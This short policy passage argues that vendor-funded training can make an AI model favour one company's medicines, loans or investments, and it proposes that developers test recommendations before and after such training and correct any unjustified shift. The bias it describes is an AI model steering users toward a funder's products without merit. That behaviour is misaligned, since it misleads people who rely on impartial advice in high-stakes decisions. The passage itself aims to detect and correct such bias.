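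Even useful training can create a preference. An assistant that has learned one drug company's information thoroughly may mention its products more often, even if nobody rewarded it for that. For medicines, loans and investments, the developer should have to test the assistant's recommendations before and after any vendor-funded training, and correct any shift that the quality of the products does not justify.
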